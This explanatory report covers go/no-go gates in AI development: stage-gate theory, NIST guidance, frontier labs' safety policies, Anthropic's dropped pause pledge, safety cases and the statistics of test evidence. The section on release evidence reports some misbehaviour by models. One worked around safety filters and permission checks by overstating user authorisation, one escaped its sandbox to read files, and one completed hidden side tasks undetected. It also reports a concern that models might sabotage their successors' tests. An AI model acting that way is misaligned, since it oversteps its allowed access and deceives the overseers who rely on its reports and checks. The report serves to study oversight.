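# Go/no-go gates in AI development, and when a gate decision can be reopened

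## What a go/no-go gate is

A go/no-go gate is a planned decision point that work may not pass without approval from someone with authority. In AI development, the decisions are whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let employees use it internally, and whether to give outsiders access. The basic outcomes are go (proceed), no-go (do not proceed) and hold (wait until a stated condition is met).

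Developers cannot reliably predict what a large model will be able to do before they train it, and their tests of the finished model are incomplete. Whoever makes the gate decision therefore relies on partial evidence, and more evidence nearly always turns up later. Whether to reopen the decision then depends a good deal on what the company decided, who decided it and what standard they applied.

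### The parts of a gate

A go/no-go gate has four parts: a question, a criterion, evidence and a person who decides. Suppose a company wants to offer a model to paying customers. The question is whether it may do so on 1 June. The criterion, which the company wrote down in March, is that the model's misuse filter must block at least 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The evidence, which arrives at the end of May, is that the filter blocked 985 of them, or 98.5%. A named executive makes the decision, which cannot be "go" under this criterion because the filter blocked less than 99%.

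Without the criterion, the same 985 looks rather good, and the people who argue that it is good enough will tend to be those who want to launch. The gate also needs the executive, because otherwise the number goes into a report that nobody has to act on. The question has to be specific too. An engineer can act on the answer to "May customers have it on 1 June, behind this filter?" but not on the answer to "Is the model safe?"

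Milestones, capability thresholds, monitoring and pauses can look like gates, but they are different things. A milestone is a date, such as the end of pretraining on 15 March, and requires no one's permission. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. A model can cross it in the middle of a training run without anyone making a decision, and crossing it triggers the requirement. The two are easy to confuse because a gate's criterion may refer to a threshold. Monitoring runs continuously and has no decision built into it. A pause is an outcome that can come from a gate, a worried engineer or an automatic shutdown.

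Recent US guidance describes monitoring, followed by a pause and then a gate. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, do significant things that nobody instructed them to do. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order tells agencies to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Operators monitor their agents for unexpected activity and shut down any they find, which is a pause.

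At the gate, before the agents restart, operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* paraphrases the guidance, operators should start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also want a structured risk assessment before the start. The guidance therefore provides a question, evidence and people who decide, but only part of the criterion. Operators can test whether a shutdown mechanism works, but "satisfied" describes a state of mind, and leaders who have not written down beforehand what would satisfy them could accept almost any level of risk.

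### Cooper's stage-gate model

The best-known model for corporate gates comes from product development. Robert G. Cooper, now professor emeritus at McMaster University, studied how teams in leading companies took very successful products from idea to launch, and turned what he saw into a procedure. He coined the term "stage-gate", which first appeared in print in 1988. *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the procedure as a new tool for managing new products.

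*Stage-Gate®* (Cooper, 2026) describes the current form of the gate process, in which a project passes through five stages after an initial search for ideas: concept, business case, development, testing and validation, and launch. A gate precedes each stage. The project team brings deliverables agreed on beforehand, such as technical results and financial analyses. Senior managers from different departments, called gatekeepers, judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and how valuable it is to the business. They then issue a decision and a plan. A go decision must include a budget, staff, a timeline and the date of the next gate. Otherwise, the team gets what Cooper calls "approval without resources".

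Cooper lists four typical outcomes: go, kill, hold and recycle. Kill ends the project. Toolshero's *Stage Gate Process by Robert Cooper explained* describes hold as the outcome for a project that is not good enough to continue now but not bad enough to shut down, and that may resume later. According to the management-training site Mind Tools, recycle sends the team back to repeat the previous stage and gather more information.

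These outcomes only roughly match AI decisions. A no-go is often milder than a kill, since a company that declines to release a model may keep using it internally. A hold, as this report uses the term, is stricter than a product manager's hold because it has a stated condition for ending it, without which it would be hard to tell from a slow no-go. Recycling is a hold that ends when a particular piece of work is done.

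In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper calls gates "forward-looking", meaning that managers use them to commit money and people to the next stage, not to report on or grade the last one. A meeting that never stops a project is not a gate in his sense. He contrasts gates with the phase reviews that NASA developed in the 1960s, which he says checked whether a project was ready to move on but not whether it was still worth continuing.

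Cooper is more flexible about the form a gate takes. In one article he criticized the stage-gate processes then in use as too slow and bureaucratic, and proposed "fuzzy gates" that are situational and conditional. Later versions he described include self-managed gates and stages that run at the same time.

Cooper cites a survey that found 88% of US firms developing new products used a form of stage-gate by 2010, and a more recent global survey that put the share using it or a similar structured process at about 54%. He owns the stage-gate trademark in Canada and Europe, so he is hardly a neutral source, and the survey categories are so broad that they show little about how strictly those firms run their gates.

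Cooper's gatekeepers chiefly judge whether a project will be profitable, whereas those at a safety gate judge whether the risk is acceptable. A model that would obviously be profitable can therefore still fail a safety gate.

### Where gates can stand in the life of a model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. This is usually followed by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a document, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Much of a model's skill as an agent comes from this step.

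*Evaluation* means testing what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Testers can start before training ends by using checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. *Internal deployment* is use inside the company that built the model, often before any public release, for example to write the company's software. *Release* gives outsiders access, either through the company's servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. *Operation* is everything after that: serving users, watching for misuse, updating the model and eventually retiring it.

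A company can place a gate before any of these steps, or at intervals within one. It may well use only some of them.

| Gate before | What someone decides there | What the company has spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whether to start the run, at what size and behind what security | Research, data, small trial runs and reserved chips, but almost none of the run's own computing |
| Reinforcement learning | Whether to train this model to act, on which tasks and with which tools | The whole pretraining run |
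| Evaluation | Whether containment is good enough to test dangerous abilities, perhaps with safeguards switched off | Most of the training, or part of it if the test is on a checkpoint |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and automated jobs may use the model, and what they may connect it to | Nearly all the training and some of the testing |
| Release | Who outside may use it, behind what safeguards, and whether the weights go out | Training, testing, safeguards and launch preparations |
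| Continued operation | Whether to keep serving it, widen access, update it or withdraw it | All of the above, plus whatever customers have built on it |

The steps overlap. A company may go back to reinforcement learning after staff have started using a model, and each update raises the question of whether the earlier go decision still applies to the new version.

The spending column also fits Cooper's reasoning poorly. He compares a gated project to five-card stud poker, in which the bets grow each round but so does the player's information. With a large model, a company spends much of the development money before anyone can test the finished model. It can limit this risk by testing checkpoints and stopping partway through training, but by the time someone decides on release, the money spent on training can't be recovered. Exposure does follow Cooper's pattern, since access can grow from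 a few researchers to the staff and then possibly to the whole public.

Engineers have designed explicit gates for more modest AI systems. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (Rauh, Süner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a life cycle for factory AI with four phases (ideation, development, operation and retirement) and approval gates between them. Approval for development releases resources, and approval for release lets the first version go to customers. Feedback loops connect the phases, and updates to a running system also need approval and a rollback procedure. The researchers based the design on a review of 11 earlier studies and checked it against their own requirements. They have not yet tested it with practitioners, so it is evidence of what careful engineers think a gated life cycle needs, but not of whether it works.

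They describe no separate gate for internal use. That seems reasonable for software that inspects machine parts, which can do little harm before someone connects it to a production line, but it would be a gap for a large AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of an incident covers actions an AI takes without instruction during development and evaluation as well as use, whether or not those actions affect an outside party. A company whose only gate is at release could therefore have an incident before it makes any go/no-go decision.

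In Cooper's process, the project team monitors a product after launch until a formal review, then hands it over to routine management. Rauh and colleagues, by contrast, continue approvals for as long as the system runs.

### The go/no-go passage in the NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, includes both a go/no-go decision and continuing review. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (who answers for what), map (what the system is for and whom it could affect), measure (testing and tracking) and manage (responding to the risks). After completing the mapping, users should know enough to "inform an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop, or deploy" a system. If they proceed, they turn to the measure and manage functions, but it is still "incumbent on" them to keep mapping as the context,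 capabilities, risks and benefits change.

"Initial" implies that other decisions come later, but the passage names none. "Design, develop, or deploy" treats three questions as one decision, though they may arise years apart and rest on very different evidence, since there is nothing to test at the design stage. The passage then requires continued assessment, but it does not require anyone to take a changed assessment back to whoever made the go decision, or specify how large a change would make that necessary.

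The passage can be read in two ways. On one reading, the company decides once and afterwards manages risk within that decision, for example by tightening a filter or adding a warning. On the other, the go is only the first in a series of decisions, and the company reconsiders it after every new assessment. A company that never revisits its decision could therefore claim to follow the passage just as well as one that revisits it every month.

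Other parts of the same text suggest a series of decisions. NIST wants the process to be iterative, with systems tested before deployment and regularly afterwards. It lists removing a system from use as one possible response to the measurement results. It also expects developers to demonstrate that a system they are about to deploy is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. This is effectively a release criterion, although it appears under the measure function rather than in the go/no-go passage. Executive leadership takes responsibility for the decisions. The text therefore contains all the parts of a gate, but in different places, and NIST adds that its actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps.

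NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the companion Playbook of suggested actions, comes closer to joining the two ideas because it uses "go/no-go" for decisions about whether to *continue* development or deployment. NIST suggests that organisations set a maximum tolerable risk above which they will not deploy a system, or will have to decommission it early, so the same limit applies to releasing a system and withdrawing it. The decision may take account of stakeholders' views but should be independent of their financial or reputational interests. If the risk is prohibitively difficult to map, a no-go decision may be appropriate, so the people who want to proceed bear some of the burden of not knowing the risk. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how often to carry out reviews.

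The notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists a revision of the framework as "in progress", with no date, and the Playbook is to follow once the framework is done. According to the same notice, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions would affect some of the neighbouring text, such as the advice that the people doing the mapping should reflect demographic diversity, but not the sentences on the initial decision or the duty to keep mapping.

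## How the criterion is set and who decides

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The largest AI developers have written their risk tolerances into safety policies, which they can also rewrite. The policies use four main kinds of criterion: a capability threshold with required safeguards, a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, a weighing of benefit against risk, and a comparison with what competitors have released. Companies tend to combine these criteria, and a model that fails one can easily pass another.

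### Capability thresholds with required safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights to a stated security standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

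Engineers can work with a criterion like this because they know in advance what they will have to build. Establishing whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder. Automated tests, with pass marks that OpenAI sets beforehand, give a first indication. The company then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which can depart from the test result in either direction.

OpenAI's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it generally requires no additional safeguards below the High threshold. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework, and it now handles political manipulation through usage rules and investigations. A model that was extraordinarily good at swaying voters could therefore pass this gate without the framework requiring any safeguards.

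### A limit on the remaining risk

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, so a very capable model can pass if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and adds a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

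The framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI does not state how probable such an incident must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. The wording could fit a yearly chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has the same kind of criterion. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks to the public) are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must deal with them before going on. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting or withholding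 the model, or recalling one already on the market. The company then assesses the risks again.

This is a proper no-go rule that applies well before release, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The company must set measurable risk tiers, justify them and allow a safety margin, so a regulator can at least ask whether it followed its own standard.

OpenAI's version of the rule is narrower in one respect. The company commits not to *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is too high, but doesn't explicitly say that development of such a model must stop. It does say that a model whose risk is within the limit may go on to further development and internal use.

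### Weighing benefit against risk

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July introduces a different test. The Risk Reports Anthropic publishes on its models are supposed to explain whether it believes the risks of training or deploying those models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

A company that weighs a model's benefits against its risks has no fixed ceiling on risk. If it expects a model to speed up vaccine research, it can accept a danger that it would refuse in a model for writing advertisements. People make many sensible decisions this way, including whether to approve a medicine with serious side effects. But the developer estimates both the benefits and the risks while earning money from the benefits, and most of the people exposed to the risks have no part in the decision.

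A company could also claim some benefits for almost any model. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research. If staying at the frontier counts as a benefit, a company can claim it for every release that keeps it there.

### Comparison with competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the danger already exists by then, so OpenAI's own caution can do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

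These conditions limit how far a company can weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocks 80%. OpenAI could go down to perhaps 85%, but not to 80%. If the rival had the same rule, it could not respond by dropping to 75%, because it would have to stay above 85%. A third company with no such rule could still lower the floor for both of them.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. Its advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. OpenAI must make a public announcement to lower the required safeguards, but the framework doesn't require one for this routine comparison.

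Suppose a company could measure the yearly chance that a model causes severe harm, and accepted no more than 1 in 1,000. Each of the invented models below would pass under only one of the criteria.

| Invented model | The only criterion it passes |
|---|---|
| Excellent at political manipulation, which the company does not track. Risk of 2 in 1,000, little benefit, nothing similar on the market. | Capability threshold |
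| Over the biology threshold and missing a required filter, but open to only 20 vetted laboratories. Risk of 0.5 in 1,000, no more useful than its predecessor, nothing similar on the market. | Limit on remaining risk |
| Over the biology threshold with a weak filter. Risk of 3 in 1,000, nothing similar on the market, but likely to speed up vaccine research enormously. | Benefit against risk |
| Over the biology threshold with a weak filter. Risk of 3 in 1,000 and little benefit, but a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filter. | Comparison with competitors |

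No company can measure the risk this precisely. The people who estimate it and the people who act on the estimate have a good deal of discretion, so it matters who they are.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In OpenAI's procedure, staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

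The chief executive or a designee makes the final go/no-go decision, and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a decision by failing to reach one. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees the process. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require leadership to get the board's approval first. The chief executive could release a model on 1 June over the advisory group's objection, and the board could reverse the decision on 3 June, after customers had used the model for two days. If OpenAI had published the weights, it couldn't get them back.

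Release is the most consistently gated step. What OpenAI must do before internal use depends on the kind of danger:

- **Biology and chemistry, High:** OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before external release, but the framework sets no equivalent condition for use by its own staff.
- **Cybersecurity, High:** OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before it uses the model internally on a large scale.
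- **Self-improvement, High:** The specific requirement is for security controls, such as protection of the weights.

At the Critical level, the gate applies during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this clause would let the company resume once it had written the standard down. But elsewhere the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, which is much more demanding.

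OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that a rewrite was under way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted the framework to cover safeguards in training and deployment together. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* classified OpenAI's model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

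OpenAI's practice has since moved beyond the 2025 text. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. Staff therefore need a go decision before they use a model outside its research enclosure, where it may have access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, but apparently does not do so automatically.

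A much smaller gate applies to individual research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. A central system checks whether the job still has permission to run and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This lets OpenAI enforce a no-go during training, though the value of this check depends on how hard it is to get a safety case approved.

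### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, but the policy did not require approval from either. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its 2026 policy as similar in purpose.

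The 2026 policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. They cover training as well as deployment, but a scheduled report is not in itself a gate.

Anthropic recognises that AI systems that staff rely on heavily inside AI companies might sabotage the training of their successors or the tests of their successors' safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that this will not happen. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its reports. It expects to meet the stricter recommendation too, but doesn't guarantee it.

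The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the relevant corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The framework requires no equivalent approval for training, although it also links the capability levels to recommended security for model weights.

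The second version of Google's framework named several internal councils that could approve a response plan. This makes it harder for an outsider to tell who can overrule the others than it is under OpenAI's procedure. A council might be harder for one impatient executive to override, but it might also leave nobody clearly responsible for a mistaken decision to proceed.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

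Anthropic made the most important recent change to a criterion. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model passed a certain capability threshold, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not do so, it pledged to pause the model's training or deployment until it could.

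Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. In May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards, which mainly protect against chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources. It then had to work out what the higher levels would require.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard even if its competitors don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

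Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own plans. One threshold in the July version concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry make safeguards for such models strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as level 3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. The old pledge required it to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, but the new policy allows it to proceed and account for the gap in a Risk Report.

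Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

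Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But US federal safety policy had made little progress, and uncertain test results were a weak argument for changing that. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels loosely enough that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

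Its central argument is that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful of them will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had stopped.

Transformer headlined its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The case against the change is that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has good reasons to drop the promise. Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023. If it could remove the promise before the higher levels came into force, outsiders have less reason to trust any later promise, including those in the new policy.

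Every developer can also argue that a rival would go ahead anyway, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic gave up a definite constraint in case one developer paused while others moved forward without strong safeguards, a situation that it conceded "has not yet arisen". It also weakened a norm that it had helped create. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed commitments to halt development among the features that company policies shared.

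Anthropic's reasons are not equally strong. A safeguard that nobody can build is a real problem, since a company that keeps its promise may have to stop indefinitely. But ambiguous tests don't require a weaker pledge. Anthropic had already handled them at level 3 by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed the threshold. It could do this because those safeguards were manageable, so the burden of the next level probably explains more of the change than the ambiguity does.

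Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as binding. The goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic grades its own progress and can change a goal, and it does not have to stop anything if it misses one.

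Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This answers the argument about competition rather well if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but at present they often can't. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

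OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The proposal would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is much easier to compare between companies than skill at making weapons, but it is only an indirect measure of danger, because two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do and how they behave.

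In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to new models. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. It also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company's old pledge would have required a delay if safeguards were missing, but Anthropic chose this delay at its own discretion and will also decide what counts as satisfactory progress.

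## What evidence a gate rests on and how it goes out of date

Developers publish much of the evidence for a large release in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards and the company's conclusions from them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

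### The evidence behind one release

In Anthropic's capability evaluations, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers a score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.22. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met all the grading criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

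Anthropic concluded from these results that the model may be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It had already treated earlier models as if they could do this, so the safeguards were in place. It was harder to establish whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a *new* weapon, and for that question Anthropic also relied on people.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's panel rated that help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. With a panel this small, the result depends a good deal on who is on it.

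Anthropic also ran a small trial with five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The biologist was a specialist in plant diseases on two teams and a generalist on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, the specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

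Although this could easily be read as a sign that the model replaces expertise, Anthropic decided that it did not, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the wider biology filters it had used for the previous model, so an error would matter less.

Anthropic tested behaviour with an automated audit, in which Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. OpenAI ran a larger simulation for GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work, and recorded about half as many flags for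 serious misbehaviour as for Sol.

Outside testers can find things that the developer missed or had little wish to look for. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had findings on Mythos 5.1's research ability that were consistent with Anthropic's. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers cannot always publish freely. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) because METR had received sensitive information.

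### How a safety case joins the evidence into an argument

A release decision needs a safety case to explain why a virology score of 0.81, a zero from one chemist and a misbehaviour rate below 0.01% together show that the model is safe enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are in place. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever makes the go/no-go decision. The reviewer should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

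In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence comes from evaluations, expert attack tests and a forecast of future improvements.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses much the same structure for the danger that the company's models act against its intentions in important work. It builds the argument from eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act unnoticed. Others are that harm from known misbehaviour is low, that severe, widespread hidden misbehaviour is very unlikely, and that the company has considered the right threats.

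Laying out the claims this way makes it easier to see which ones a new finding affects. Mythos 5.1, which came after the models in that report, is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. This finding is directly relevant to the first claim. Anthropic argued in the system card that it did not raise the risk above the August assessment. But in that assessment, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

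In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and update it until the system is retired. They can then argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. Most AI safety cases are based instead on testers having found nothing wrong with the finished model. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

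This criticism seems largely right, although AI developers are worse off than aircraft engineers because they understand much less about why their product behaves as it does. Buhl and colleagues also concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades. A safety case organises evidence and exposes weak steps, but it can't make up for tests that were too small.

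### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model completes 300 test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p after n clean runs. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n when n is large. A popular model could do a million tasks in a short time, and a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean runs.

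The rule also assumes the runs are independent and resemble real use. The company may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of the same request than from one request. And if the graders can't recognise a failure, they count that run as clean.

Testing of this kind could not come close to establishing the objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Showing directly that an event has a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without the event. A company with such an objective has to rely on arguments about what the model can't do or what its safeguards would stop, and those arguments also have weak points.

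Large-scale monitoring can measure rare failures. Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% means fewer than 100 cases per million outputs, and a test with 300 tasks would probably miss failures that rare. But the company could get that figure only by letting its staff use the model first, so it didn't have the figure when it decided to let them.

### Working an update through

How much a test result should change a decision depends partly on how often safe and unsafe models pass the test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is unsafe to release, and its test passes 95% of safe models but also 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this, 200 would be unsafe and 60 of those would pass, along with 760 of the 800 safe models. So 60 of the 820 models that pass are unsafe, and a pass lowers the chance that the new model is unsafe from 20% to about 7%.

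Whether 7% is low enough depends on what the company and everyone else could gain or lose. Let B be the gain from releasing a safe model and L the loss from releasing an unsafe one, both compared with not releasing. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, a release is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10%.

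Suppose that after its release the model is involved in an incident that 40% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones would have. About 24 of the 60 unsafe models that passed would have such an incident, as would about 15 of the 760 safe ones. The chance that this model is unsafe is now 24 out of about 39, or 61%.

| What the company knows | Chance that the model is unsafe | Decision with a 10% limit |
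|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial estimate | 20% | No-go |
| The model passed the test | 7% | Go |
| The model passed, then had the incident | 61% | No-go |

Although the criterion is the same in every row, the company had good reason to say go after the test and has good reason to say no-go after the incident.

The go decision was also rather fragile. Any new evidence 1.4 times as likely to appear with an unsafe model as with a safe one would have pushed the chance that the model was unsafe back over 10%. If the company had started from a 40% chance instead of 20%, the pass would have lowered it only to about 17%, which is still too high. If the loss were 19 times the gain, the limit would be 5%, and even the original result would not have justified a release.

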